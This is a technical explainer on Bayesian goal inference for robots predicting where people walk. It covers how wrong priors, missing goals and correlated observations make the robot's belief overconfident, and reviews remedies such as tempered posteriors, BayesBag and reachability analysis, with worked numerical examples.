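# Bayesian goal inference for predicting human motion when the prior or the set of goals is wrong

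## How does a robot infer where a person is going?

Bayesian goal inference predicts where a person will walk. A robot that shares a room with people, such as a delivery cart or a small drone, starts with a list of places a person might be heading. It observes the person's first steps and computes how probable each place has become. It uses those probabilities to predict where the person may be a few seconds later, and plans its own path around those positions. The method works well when the person is walking to one of the listed places in roughly the way the model describes. Otherwise the forecast can be confident but wrong, and the robot may steer into the person's path.

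Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorts predictors of human motion into four families. Physics-based predictors extrapolate from the person's current motion, for instance by assuming constant velocity, and tend to miss anything that depends on the person's purpose. Pattern-based predictors, many of them neural networks, learn from large collections of recorded behaviour and perform poorly on behaviour unlike the recordings. Robust predictors cover everything the person could physically do. Planning-based predictors, which include goal inference, assume the person has an objective, usually to get somewhere. Bajcsy judges that planning-based predictors perform more consistently on unfamiliar data than learned ones, but are highly sensitive to whether the designer has chosen the right model of the person.

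### Planning in reverse

An observer sees a person's actions and has to infer the goal, which is the reverse of planning, where the goal is given and the actions have to be worked out. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people infer goals by inverting a probabilistic model of rational action. That is, they ask which goal would have made the observed actions likely.

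Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the proposal on 16 participants. Each watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and at certain pauses rated how likely each goal was. The ratings followed the Bayesian calculation closely, even in subtle cases. In one maze, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated B less likely before the dot had turned towards any goal. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the goal to change along the way.

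Unlike a robot in a hotel lobby, the participants had a complete list of possible destinations, because the experimenters had marked each one with a letter.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied this kind of reasoning to robots that move among people. Their method learned a cost for features of the surroundings from observed behaviour, and assumed that people reach their destinations efficiently, though not perfectly. Because the costs attach to features rather than particular spots, the forecasts carry over to a rearranged room or a different building. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, calls the work influential. *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the method is limited in practice because somebody has to locate the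 possible destinations beforehand, and this finite list is called the goal set.

### From a step to a belief

The calculation needs a description of how the person moves. In the simplest version the person's state is a position x on the floor, the action u is a heading, and the speed v is constant. The dynamics are then

x(t+1) = x(t) + v·Δt·(cos u, sin u)

where Δt is the time between two observations. The robot measures positions, not headings, and recovers the heading by solving this equation for u. In the laboratory a motion-capture system supplies the positions about 200 times a second.

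The example used from here on simplifies one in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), which studies a person whose real destination lies between two modelled ones. A person walks at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes one reading per second, so each step in the calculation is 1 metre long. The goal set contains g₁, at +45° from straight ahead, and g₂, at −45°. Both are so far away that their directions hardly change as the person walks. Before the first observation, the robot gives each goal a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are the prior.

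The robot also needs an action model, which gives the probability of each heading for a person at a given position with a given goal. Bansal and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on the direction of the goal:

P(u | x, g) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − μ(g))² / 2σ²)

Here μ(g) is the direction from x to g, and σ is the heading noise, set to π/4 (45°). With this much noise, about a third of all steps would deviate from the direct line to the goal by more than 45°.

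Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. If b(g) is the belief, meaning the probability of goal g at this moment, then after a heading u the new belief is

b′(g) = P(u | x, g)·b(g) / Σ P(u | x, g̃)·b(g̃)

with the sum running over every goal g̃ in the goal set. Suppose the person's first step goes straight towards g₁, at a heading of +45°:

| Goal | Prior | Angle between step and goal | Density (per radian) | Prior × density | New belief |
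|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.5 | 0° | 0.508 | 0.254 | 0.88 |
| g₂ | 0.5 | 90° | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.12 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.288. Odds give the same answer more quickly. The step points directly towards g₁ and is two standard deviations away from the direction of g₂, so it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under g₁, and the odds in favour of g₁ rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1. In general, a heading of u degrees multiplies these odds by exp(2u/45). A second step at +45° raises the probability of g₁ to 0.98, and a third lowers the probability of g₂ to about 1 in 400.

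The rule treats each reading as independent of the last, given the goal. At one reading per second that may be tolerable. If the robot ran the same update on each of 200 motion-capture frames a second, it would reach a probability of 0.9975 after three frames, or 15 milliseconds, from a fraction of one stride. The update rate is therefore a modelling choice, and Bansal and colleagues give the observation frequency its own parameter in their equations.

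### The noisily rational model

The Gaussian describes headings and nothing else. A more general action model starts from how well an action serves the goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it as

P(u | x, g; β) = exp(β·Q(x, u, g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, ũ, g))

where the sum runs over all available actions ũ. (In this formula u stands for the whole step, its length as well as its direction.) The quantity Q is the value of the action for reaching the goal. For a person who wants to walk the shortest way, it is minus the length of the step, minus the distance that remains afterwards. An action that adds one metre to the total route is thus less probable than a direct one by a factor of e^β. This is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann-rational. Bajcsy traces it to econometrics and mathematical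 psychology.

At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the shortest route. β is usually called the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues prefer "model confidence" because a person who looks irrational may have a reason the model leaves out. Their robot estimates β while it operates.

In the running example, the belief about the person's goal depends heavily on β. A one-metre step straight towards g₁ brings the person one metre closer to g₁ and practically no closer to g₂, so it multiplies the odds of g₁ over g₂ by e^β. With β = 2 the factor is 7.4, the same as with the Gaussian. Fisac and colleagues compared their adaptive method with two fixed settings, β = 0.05 and β = 10. With β = 0.05, the same one-metre step moves the belief in g₁ from 0.5 to 0.51, while with β = 10 it leaves g₂ with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

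### From belief to forecast

The robot has to avoid the person's future positions, and a belief about goals is only a means to those. To get them, it runs the action model forward. Take one goal g as given. The probability of each position at the next time step is

P(x(t+1) | g) = Σ P(x(t+1) | x(t), u)·P(u | x(t), g)·P(x(t) | g)

summed over all current positions x(t) and all actions u. With the simple dynamics above, the first factor is 1 if the action leads from x(t) to x(t+1) and 0 if it does not. The robot repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of its planning horizon, usually a few seconds away. It then averages over the goals, with the current belief as the weights:

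P(x(t+k)) = Σ b(g)·P(x(t+k) | g)

Baker and colleagues used the same kind of weighted average in 2009 to model how people predict someone's next actions.

After the first step in the running example, the belief is 0.88 for g₁ and 0.12 for g₂. With heading noise of 45°, each metre walked brings the person only 0.73 metres nearer the goal on average. The forecast for three seconds ahead therefore consists of two clouds, one towards each goal, centred about 2.2 metres from the person along the two diagonals. Each cloud's share of the probability equals the belief in its goal. Each has a standard deviation of about a metre across its diagonal, so they overlap in the middle. A planner will normally ignore positions whose probability is below a small state threshold, ε, because a Gaussian gives some probability to almost every position.

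This forecast assumes that the person keeps the same goal. Bajcsy also describes a version in which the person may switch goals at every time step, which restores some probability to movement toward g₂ even when the current belief strongly favours g₁. The running example keeps the goal fixed.

### A forecast without goals

At the opposite extreme is a predictor that makes no claim about purposes. The forward reachable set contains every position that the person could physically reach by a given time:

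R(t) = {all x(t) that some sequence of headings can produce from x(0)}

In the running example, the set of positions the person could reach within time t is a disc around them with radius v·t, where v is their assumed maximum speed. After three seconds the radius is 3 metres and the area is about 28 square metres. Computing the set requires no prior, goal set or action model, and the person can leave it only by moving faster than the designer assumed.

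Bajcsy scores predictors on accuracy, which is whether the person's actual future positions fall inside the prediction, and on conservatism, which is the share of the forward reachable set that the prediction covers. Predicting the full set scores 100% on both by construction, but it can leave the robot no room to move. Fisac and colleagues flew a simulated quadcopter at up to 0.25 metres per second over a square floor 3.66 metres wide. A person walking at 1 metre per second from the middle of that floor can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, in which time the quadcopter covers at most 65 centimetres. A planner that had to avoid the full set would have nowhere to fly. When Bajcsy tested a small wheeled robot with a pedestrian, planning around the full set forced the robot off the test area.

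Part of this caution is unnecessary even in principle, because the set doesn't include the robot's ability to dodge later, once it has seen more. But a designer who doesn't use the full set has to rely on the goal model, at least to exclude unlikely actions, so it matters how that model can be wrong.

### Three errors

A wrong prior is the mildest case. Suppose the person is walking to g₁ and both goals are on the list, but the robot starts with only 0.1 on g₁, perhaps because most of yesterday's visitors went to g₂. The early forecasts will favour g₂, but each step towards g₁ still multiplies the odds on g₁ by 7.4, so the error starts to shrink from the first step. The exception is a prior of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal with zero prior stays at zero however far the person walks towards it, just as if it were not on the list.

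A goal missing from the robot's list causes a different problem. Suppose the person walks straight ahead to g₃, an unlisted destination midway between g₁ and g₂. The denominator in Bayes' rule sums only over the listed goals, so the beliefs in g₁ and g₂ add up to 1 after every step, however badly both goals explain what the person is doing. The model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the person. A longer list would not always help. Fisac and colleagues mention people who pace while on the phone or search for a mislaid object, and it is hard to say what destination the designer should have listed for them.

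The action model can also be wrong when the goal set and the prior are both right. For example, a person going to g₂ might take a first step at a heading of +20° to avoid a coffee spill that the robot has not detected. That step multiplies the odds in favour of g₁ by 2.4, and the belief in the wrong goal rises to 0.71. In Bajcsy's simulation, the belief swung sharply to the wrong goal as the person went around an unmodelled obstacle. A badly chosen σ or β causes less obvious errors. If people walk less directly than the model assumes, the robot treats each step as stronger evidence than it is.

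Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, raise a deeper objection to noisily rational models, which treat every departure from the best route as random noise in the choice of action, even though people also plan badly. In one of their puzzles, an agent uses its only key on the nearest door, gets closer to the gem it wants, and is then stuck. They instead model the agent as a planner that searches only so far ahead before it acts, which lets an observer infer the goal even from a failed attempt. Someone crossing an open room has little planning to get wrong, so the objection probably matters less there than in an unfamiliar building with locked doors and dead ends.

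A robot that observes only headings cannot easily tell which of these errors it has. One step straight ahead fits the missing goal g₃ perfectly, but it is also only one standard deviation from the direction of g₁, well within the action model's normal variation for a person going there.

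## What happens to the belief when the true goal is not in the model?

If a person is walking to a place that is missing from the goal set, the belief usually shifts to the listed goal nearest to the person's direction and concentrates on it more with every step, so watching for longer makes the error worse. This happens because the last step of Bayes' rule divides the beliefs in the listed goals so that they add up to 1.

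### What the division removes

Call the densities of the observed step under the two goals L₁ and L₂. If both goals start at 0.5, the new belief in g₁ is

b′(g₁) = 0.5·L₁ / (0.5·L₁ + 0.5·L₂) = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

If both densities were a thousand times smaller, the belief would be the same, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The belief depends only on how the listed goals compare with each other, so it doesn't measure how well any of them fits the observed motion.

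One person in the running example might step straight ahead, 45° from the direction of each goal, while another turns round and walks away from both. The action model gives the first person's step a density of 0.31 per radian under either goal. The second person's heading is 135°, or three standard deviations, from the direction of each goal, and its density is 0.0056. Walking away is thus 55 times less probable than walking ahead, whichever goal the person has, yet the belief is 0.5 for each goal in both cases. The two cases differ in the denominator of Bayes' rule, 0.31 for the first person and 0.0056 for the second, which is the density that the robot gave the step before observing it. The robot normally discards this number after dividing by it.

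*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in robots that learn what a person wants. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but none of the objectives in the robot's model involves distance to the table. The robot treats the push as evidence about which of its objectives is correct, without checking whether any is. Keeping a full probability distribution over the objectives does not help, because the distribution only represents uncertainty about which of the listed objectives is correct.

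### Ten steps towards an unlisted goal

Suppose now that the person heads for an unlisted goal at +10°. Each step misses the direction of g₁ by 35° and that of g₂ by 55°. Under the Gaussian action model, the logarithm of the odds in favour of g₁ therefore rises at each step by

(55² − 35²) / (2·45²) ≈ 0.44

The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. A gain of 0.44 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.56, and the gains add up:

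| Steps at +10° | Odds of g₁ to g₂ | Belief in g₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 9.2 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 85 to 1 | 0.988 |
| 20 | 7,300 to 1 | 0.9999 |

No single step looks odd, because more than four in ten steps by people who really are going to g₁ would miss its direction by 35° or more. But if the steps were independent, the average of ten headings would have a standard deviation of 45°/√10, or about 14°, so an average of +10° lies 2.5 standard deviations from the direction of g₁. Someone going to g₁ would produce an average at least that far off about one time in 70. A statistician who tested g₁ on its own would probably reject it just when the robot's belief in it reaches 0.988. Both results can hold because the steps fit g₁ badly but fit g₂ much worse.

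Bobu and colleagues point out that a wrong hypothesis can often explain one input fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the misfit for noise. The problem becomes clear only after many inputs, when no single hypothesis can explain them all.

The running example puts the goals so far away that their directions stay fixed. With nearer goals, the false evidence can build up faster. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are each 10 metres from the starting point. After the person walks 5 metres at +10°, g₁ is at +71° and g₂ is at −75°. The next step at +10° misses g₁ by 61° and g₂ by 85°. It adds 0.86 nats in favour of g₁, nearly twice as much as the first step, even though the person is further off course for g₁ than at the start.

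A person who walks at exactly 0° misses both goals by 45° at every step, so the robot's belief stays at 50/50. That belief still means that the person is going to either g₁ or g₂, and it gives no probability to anywhere in between. After ten steps straight ahead, the person's average heading is more than three standard deviations from the average expected of someone walking to either goal, but the robot's belief is the same as it was before the first step.

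### Where the belief ends up in general

Statisticians have studied this situation for sixty years. They measure how far a model lies from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p(u) be the density of the headings that the person really takes, and q(u | g) the density that the action model gives them for goal g. The divergence is

D(p‖q_g) = E[log p(u) − log q(u | g)]

where E is the average over the person's real headings. It is zero when the two densities agree, and it grows as the model gives less and less density to what the person actually does. For two Gaussians with the same σ, whose centres lie d apart, it equals d²/2σ². If the person's headings scatter around +10° with the 45° of noise that the robot assumes, the divergence is 0.30 nats for g₁ and 0.75 nats for g₂.

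The difference between those two numbers is the 0.44 nats per step in the table. In the subtraction log p(u) cancels, which leaves the average of log q(u | g₁) − log q(u | g₂), and that is what Bayes' rule adds to the log-odds at each step. After n steps,

log-odds(n) = log-odds(0) + Σ [log q(uᵢ | g₁) − log q(uᵢ | g₂)] ≈ log-odds(0) + n·[D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)]

where q₁ and q₂ stand for the densities under the two goals. By the law of large numbers, the sum eventually grows in proportion to n. If g₁ has the smaller divergence, the log-odds rise without limit and the belief in g₁ tends to 1. The prior contributes only the constant at the front, so a better prior over the same two goals can delay the outcome but cannot prevent it.

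Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established the general form of this result, in which the posterior concentrates on a subset of the model as observations accumulate. That subset may contain more than one member. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, studied infinite-dimensional models, which no fixed number of parameters can describe, and derived how fast the posterior concentrates on the members with the smallest divergence. Their theorem has four main conditions: the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the smallest divergence is finite, the prior gives enough probability to members close to the best one, and the model is not too complex, as measured by how many sets it takes to cover it.

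A set of two goals meets the conditions on the prior and on complexity as long as neither goal has a prior of zero. The requirement of finite divergence excludes only a person who never deviates from +10°, because that person's divergence from every Gaussian is infinite, although the arithmetic in the table still holds. The requirement that all observations come from one fixed distribution fails when the directions of the goals change along the way. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) discusses a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but not identically distributed. This is closer to a person crossing a room, but it still assumes independence, the condition that walking violates most seriously.

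Rich models can behave worse than this. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression problem in which about half of the data points fell exactly on the origin, while the model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The closest member of the model was a flat line, which had a substantial prior. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted from that line to increasingly complicated curves. A list of two goals is too small for this failure, but it might occur in a large learned model of human motion. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that the extent of the problem in real data needs further study.

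If the robot instead infers the direction of the goal as a continuous angle, the true direction, +10°, is among the possibilities, and the posterior settles around it. But Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the width of the posterior can still be badly wrong when another part of the model is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes 15° of heading noise and the person's real noise is 45°. The robot's 95% interval for the direction is then a third as wide as it should be, and it contains the true direction only about half the time. If the robot assumes 45° and the real noise is 15°, the interval is three times too wide.

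### When two goals fit equally badly

For the person walking at 0°, g₁ and g₂ tie because their divergences are equal. Kleijn and van der Vaart discussed nearly the same case in 2006, with a true mean of 0 and a model that allows only means of −1 or below and +1 or above. They proved that the posterior concentrates around the tied members, but this result doesn't determine how the probability is split between them. They called the example somewhat artificial, but it is quite ordinary for a robot in a building, where it occurs when a person walks toward an unlisted door halfway between two listed ones.

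When two wrong models are equally close to the truth, any randomness in the data generally pushes the belief away from 50/50. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, demonstrates this with a fair coin and two models that put the probability of heads at 0.45 and 0.55. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.55 by 1.22, and each tail divides them by the same factor. In 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 32, and 1.22 to the power of 32 is about 600. The posterior thus ends up with nearly all its probability on one model, and which one depends on chance.

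Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that this happens in general. If two models fit equally badly and the observations are independent, the posterior probability of either one tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. As more data arrive, it may swing between the two extremes indefinitely. The theorem requires the evidence to vary from one observation to the next, so it does not apply to the perfectly steady walker at 0°. Even when one model is slightly better, the posterior can put nearly all its probability on the worse one until the sample is large.

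The problem also occurs in other fields. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses it to explain why Bayesian methods assign spuriously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in economics and neuroscience, and notes that a moderate change in the sample can shift the posterior from one model to another.

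If a walker's headings vary independently around 0° with a standard deviation of 15°, there is about a 30% chance that the belief in one of the goals exceeds 0.9 after ten steps, and about a 74% chance after 100. But after 100 steps such a walker would typically be about 2.6 metres off the line to the door, whereas real people correct their course.

The correction matters because the evidence in this example depends almost entirely on how far the person has moved sideways. For small angles, the log-odds in favour of g₁ are about 2.5 times the distance in metres that the person has moved towards g₁'s side of the line. Half a metre gives a belief in g₁ of 0.78, and a full metre gives 0.93. At one reading per second, the robot's belief in either goal therefore never rises above about 0.78 if the person stays within half a metre of the straight line to the middle door. The coin-flip result overstates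 the danger for a purposeful walker observed this slowly, but most robots observe faster.

### Counting one decision many times

When the robot takes ten readings per second instead of one, each heading from a person walking at +10° still adds 0.44 nats. The odds therefore reach 85 to 1 after one second instead of ten, yet the robot has learned almost nothing extra, because the person chose a direction once and has kept to it.

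The update still treats each heading as independent of the last. But whatever turned the person 35° away from g₁ in one frame, such as a table in the way or a different destination, nearly always still affects their heading in the next. In lecture slides on learning with wrong models, Fudenberg (2024) lists a mistaken belief in independence among the common forms of misspecification.

A standard approximation gives a rough size for the error. If neighbouring headings have correlation ρ, and the correlation decays geometrically with the gap between readings, then n readings carry about as much information as n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a hundred readings are equivalent to about five independent ones. If the robot treats every reading as independent, ten seconds of walking at +10°, at ten readings per second, give log-odds of 44 nats in favour of the wrong goal, or about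 10¹⁹ to 1. Allowing for the correlation reduces the log-odds to 2.3 nats, or about 10 to 1.

With frequent sampling, a steady course also no longer protects the person at 0°. The less a person walks between readings, the less they have to drift sideways to produce the same amount of evidence. At the motion-capture rate of 200 readings per second, the person walks 5 millimetres between readings, and drifting 5 millimetres to one side counts for as much as drifting a metre did before. People sway by a few centimetres as they walk. A sway of 2 centimetres towards g₁ would produce odds of more than 26,000 to 1, and the next stride could reverse them.

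How much the sampling rate affects the belief depends on the action model. In the noisily rational model, the value of a step depends on its length in metres, so a step a tenth as long carries about a tenth of the evidence. If β stays fixed, the total evidence depends on the distance walked and hardly at all on the number of readings. With β = 2, walking ten metres at +10° produces odds of about 136 to 1 at any sampling rate. This removes the double counting, but the robot is still just as wrong about where the person is going.

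### Giving each observation less weight

Giordano traces the overconfidence to the factor n, which multiplies the average evidence per observation. The same factor allows Bayesian inference to pick out a correct model that is only slightly better than its rivals, so it cannot simply go. Statisticians have instead proposed to shrink it. In a tempered posterior, each density carries an exponent η, often called the learning rate:

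b_η(g) ∝ b₀(g) · Π P(uᵢ | xᵢ, g)^η

Here b₀ is the prior and the product runs over all steps so far. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the belief stays equal to the prior. Under the Gaussian action model, an exponent of η has the same effect on the belief as increasing the heading noise from σ to σ/√η, although the robot can keep the original σ when it forecasts positions.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) provides a justification for such updates. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function, which scores how badly each hypothesis accounts for an observation, and weights each hypothesis by its prior times e to the power of minus the accumulated loss. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the true likelihood, the result is Bayes' rule. Multiplying that loss by η gives the tempered posterior. The designer can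 therefore update beliefs without claiming that the action model is true, but has to decide how much weight to give the loss. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, a 2018 paper on the same framework, stresses that this weight needs calibrating against the prior.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data, based on how well the posterior at each stage performs on the observations that follow. In one of their curve-fitting examples, with 100 data points, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and performed very well, while ordinary Bayes fitted the noise. The best η depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in advance, and they report that estimating η by Bayesian means did not lower it nearly enough. A robot that sees a stranger for five seconds has little data, so in practice it would probably have to use an η chosen from earlier recordings of other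 people.

Applied to the running example at one reading per second, tempering has these effects:

| η | Belief in g₁ after ten steps at +10° | Steps at +10° until the odds reach 85 to 1 | Steps straight towards g₁ until the odds reach 85 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 100 | 23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | never | never |

A smaller η delays false certainty, which may be enough for a robot that will share a room with someone for only a few seconds, but it also delays true certainty. A step straight towards g₁ carries 4.5 times as much evidence as a step at +10°, and multiplying both by η doesn't change that ratio. For any fixed η above zero, the belief in g₁ still tends to 1 if the person keeps walking at +10°, so no setting of η lets the robot become confident about a person who is going to g₁ while staying doubtful about one who is not.

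Tempering is better suited to correcting the double counting. With a correlation of 0.9 between readings, setting η to 1/19 reduces the evidence by the same factor as the approximation above. This corrects the robot's overestimate of how much information the observations provided. Tempering does not fix the missing goal, because the formula for b_η still divides a total probability of 1 between g₁ and g₂. The same is true whatever loss function the designer uses in place of the likelihood. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some departures from Bayes' rule can outperform it in the setting that Berk studied, but changing how the robot weighs its hypotheses does not add the missing goal.

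Huggins and Miller propose another remedy, BayesBag. It resamples the observations many times with replacement, computes the posterior for each sample and averages the posteriors. When two models fit equally badly, the averaged probability of either one is much less likely to be near 0 or 1 than the ordinary posterior is. This helps with the person who sways around 0°, because different samples will favour different goals. For the person who walks steadily at +10°, every sample of ten steps contains the same ten headings, so the averaged belief in g₁ is still 0.988.

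## How long does a wrong prior mislead the robot?

If the person's goal is on the robot's list but has too low a prior probability, Bayes' rule eventually corrects the mistake. How long this takes depends on how far the belief has to move and how much evidence each step provides. The spacing of the goals usually matters more than the size of the mistake, because a person would take nearly the same steps toward two goals in nearly the same direction, so each step provides little evidence about which goal is right.

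### Counting the steps

Suppose the person is walking to g₁ and the headings follow the action model. The log-odds in favour of g₁ then rise by D = d²/2σ² per step on average, where d is now the angle between the two goals. Moving the belief in g₁ from b₀ to b₁ therefore takes about

n ≈ [log(b₁/(1 − b₁)) − log(b₀/(1 − b₀))] / D

steps. A prior of 0.01 corresponds to log-odds of −4.6 and a belief of 0.9 to +2.2, so the log-odds have to rise by 6.8 nats. With the goals 90° apart, as in the running example, each step supplies 2 nats. The belief in g₁ goes from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97, and passes 0.9 on the fourth step. If the goals were only 20° apart, each step would supply 0.099 nats and the same recovery would take 69 steps.

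| Prior on the true goal | Change needed (nats) | Steps to 0.9, goals 90° apart | Goals 45° apart | Goals 20° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3 | 9 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 4 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 5 | 19 | 93 |

Lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 adds one step at 90° and 24 at 20°. Halving the angle between the goals roughly quadruples the number of steps, because the evidence per step falls with the square of the angle. Tempering at η = 0.1 increases the 4 steps to 34.

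These counts are for a person who walks straight towards g₁ on every step. If the person's heading has the 45° of noise assumed in the model, the evidence is the same on average but varies between walks. With a prior of 0.01 and goals 20° apart, the belief after 69 steps would still be below 0.9 in about half of all walks. It would take about 164 steps for the belief to be above 0.9 in 95% of walks. With goals 90° apart, 9 steps are enough to reach that 95%.

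Few rooms are 69 metres long, so suppose instead that g₁ and g₂ are two doors, each 10 metres from the person and 3.5 metres from each other. The angle between them is 20° at the start and widens as the person walks towards g₁, so later steps give more evidence. Even so, from a prior of 0.01, the belief in g₁ is only 0.02 after 5 metres. It is 0.26 when the person is a metre from the door and 0.67 when they arrive, so the robot's forecast favours the wrong door until the last metre.

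A goal with a prior of exactly zero, or log-odds of minus infinity, stays at zero whatever the robot observes. Rounding can produce a zero even if the designer never enters one. Suppose a program starts from 50/50 in the running example, stores only the belief in g₂, and treats the remainder as the belief in g₁. If the person walks straight towards g₂, the belief in g₂ rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic after 19 readings, or about a tenth of a second at 200 readings a second. It then stays at 1 even if the person turns towards g₁.

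### The belief as part of the state

People don't always walk straight to where they are going, so a cautious planner needs to know how long the recovery could take, as well as how long it usually takes. Bansal and colleagues answer this by putting the belief into the state, next to the person's position. In the running example, the joint state has three numbers: two coordinates on the floor and the belief in g₁. One step towards g₁ moves it from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.71, 0.88). In continuous time, they describe the change in belief by

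db/dt = γ·(b⁺ − b) + k(b)

where b⁺ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the current heading, and γ is the observation frequency. The term k(b) covers changes in the person's own intentions and is zero if the goal is fixed.

Once the belief is part of the state, the designer can use reachability analysis, a technique from control theory that computes which states a system can reach under a given set of inputs. Here the inputs are the person's headings. The robot doesn't control these, but the analysis can find the sequence of headings that would change the belief fastest or slowest.

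Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, set out the search in discrete steps. They define a function l(z) that is zero or negative when the joint state z meets the target, such as a belief of at least 0.9 in the true goal. Working backwards from the end of the horizon, where V equals l, they compute

V_t(z) = min{ l(z), min over u of V_{t+Δt}(f(z, u)) }

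where f takes one step and performs one Bayesian update. Wherever V is zero or negative, some sequence of headings reaches the target in the time left. This gives the minimum time to learn the goal. Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives the longest time that the person could delay the target.

The maximum would be useless if the person could move in any way, since someone going to g₁ could walk to g₂ first. The search therefore covers only headings whose density under the true goal is at least some threshold δ. In the running example with δ = 0.4, those are the headings within 31° of the direction of g₁. If the person walks straight towards g₁, the robot's probability for g₁ takes three steps to rise from a prior of 0.1 to 0.9. The fastest allowed heading is +76°, which exaggerates the turn away from g₂ and takes two steps. The slowest is +14°, which takes eight.

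The maximum time is very sensitive to the threshold δ. If δ is below 0.308, the allowed headings include 0°, which is equally probable under both goals and so supplies no evidence. The person could keep to that heading indefinitely, and the maximum time would be infinite. A finite maximum therefore depends on the designer's judgement that people going to g₁ will not walk too ambiguously.

### The fastest and slowest ways to learn

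Bansal and colleagues applied the analysis to a robot that has to decide whether a person is walking with a purpose or at random. A purposeful person walks straight ahead with a heading noise of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, while a random one takes every heading with equal probability. The person is purposeful, but the robot starts with a belief of only 0.1 that this is so. Its belief reached 0.9 after 3.2 seconds when the person walked exactly straight, the most informative behaviour, and after 11.2 seconds when the person held a steady 15° off course, the least informative.

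The times are proportional to the number of readings needed to gain the required 4.4 nats in favour of purposeful walking. A straight step supplies 3.2 nats, so two readings are enough. A heading exactly at the threshold, which was 0.3 in this experiment, supplies 0.63 nats, so seven are needed. The ratio of 7 to 2 equals the ratio of 11.2 to 3.2 seconds. The published angle of 15° agrees less well. With the stated noise and threshold, the cut-off falls at 13°, and a heading of 15° would be slightly more probable under random walking, so it would lower the belief in purposeful walking. The published angle is presumably rounded or an effect of the computational grid.

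In a simulated living room with two possible destinations, Bajcsy and colleagues found that a person could speed up the robot's learning by moving to the side early instead of taking the most efficient route, and could delay it by zigzagging. For one destination, the robot's belief reached 0.9 after 1.03 seconds with the efficient route and 5.13 seconds with the zigzag. For the other, the times were 2.05 and 3.08 seconds. Few pedestrians try to confuse a robot, so the zigzag times are best understood as upper bounds, but someone walking between tables may produce a similar path by accident.

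The designer can also choose a prior that keeps recovery short whichever goal is true. With two goals and the same heading noise for both, the best choice is 50/50, because the belief then needs to gain only 2.2 nats either way. A prior of 0.99 on one goal saves time if that goal is the true one, but the belief must gain 6.8 nats if it is not.

A robot sometimes learns fastest when its starting estimate is away from the middle of the range. In another simulation, set in a bookstore, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate how much weight a person gives to avoiding obstacles rather than reaching the goal. The robot updated its estimate by gradient descent, making a small correction after each observation. If it started at 0.9, meaning a strong wish to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1. If it started at 0.25, it could learn any other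 weight in under 2.2 seconds. Obstacles blocked the direct path, so even a person who cared only about the goal had to begin by walking around them, which looked like a wish to avoid them.

### Which maximum a planner needs

A robot that doesn't know which goal is true has a separate maximum time for each. Bansal and colleagues print the overall maximum as the smaller of the two:

T_max = min{T_max(g₁), T_max(g₂)}

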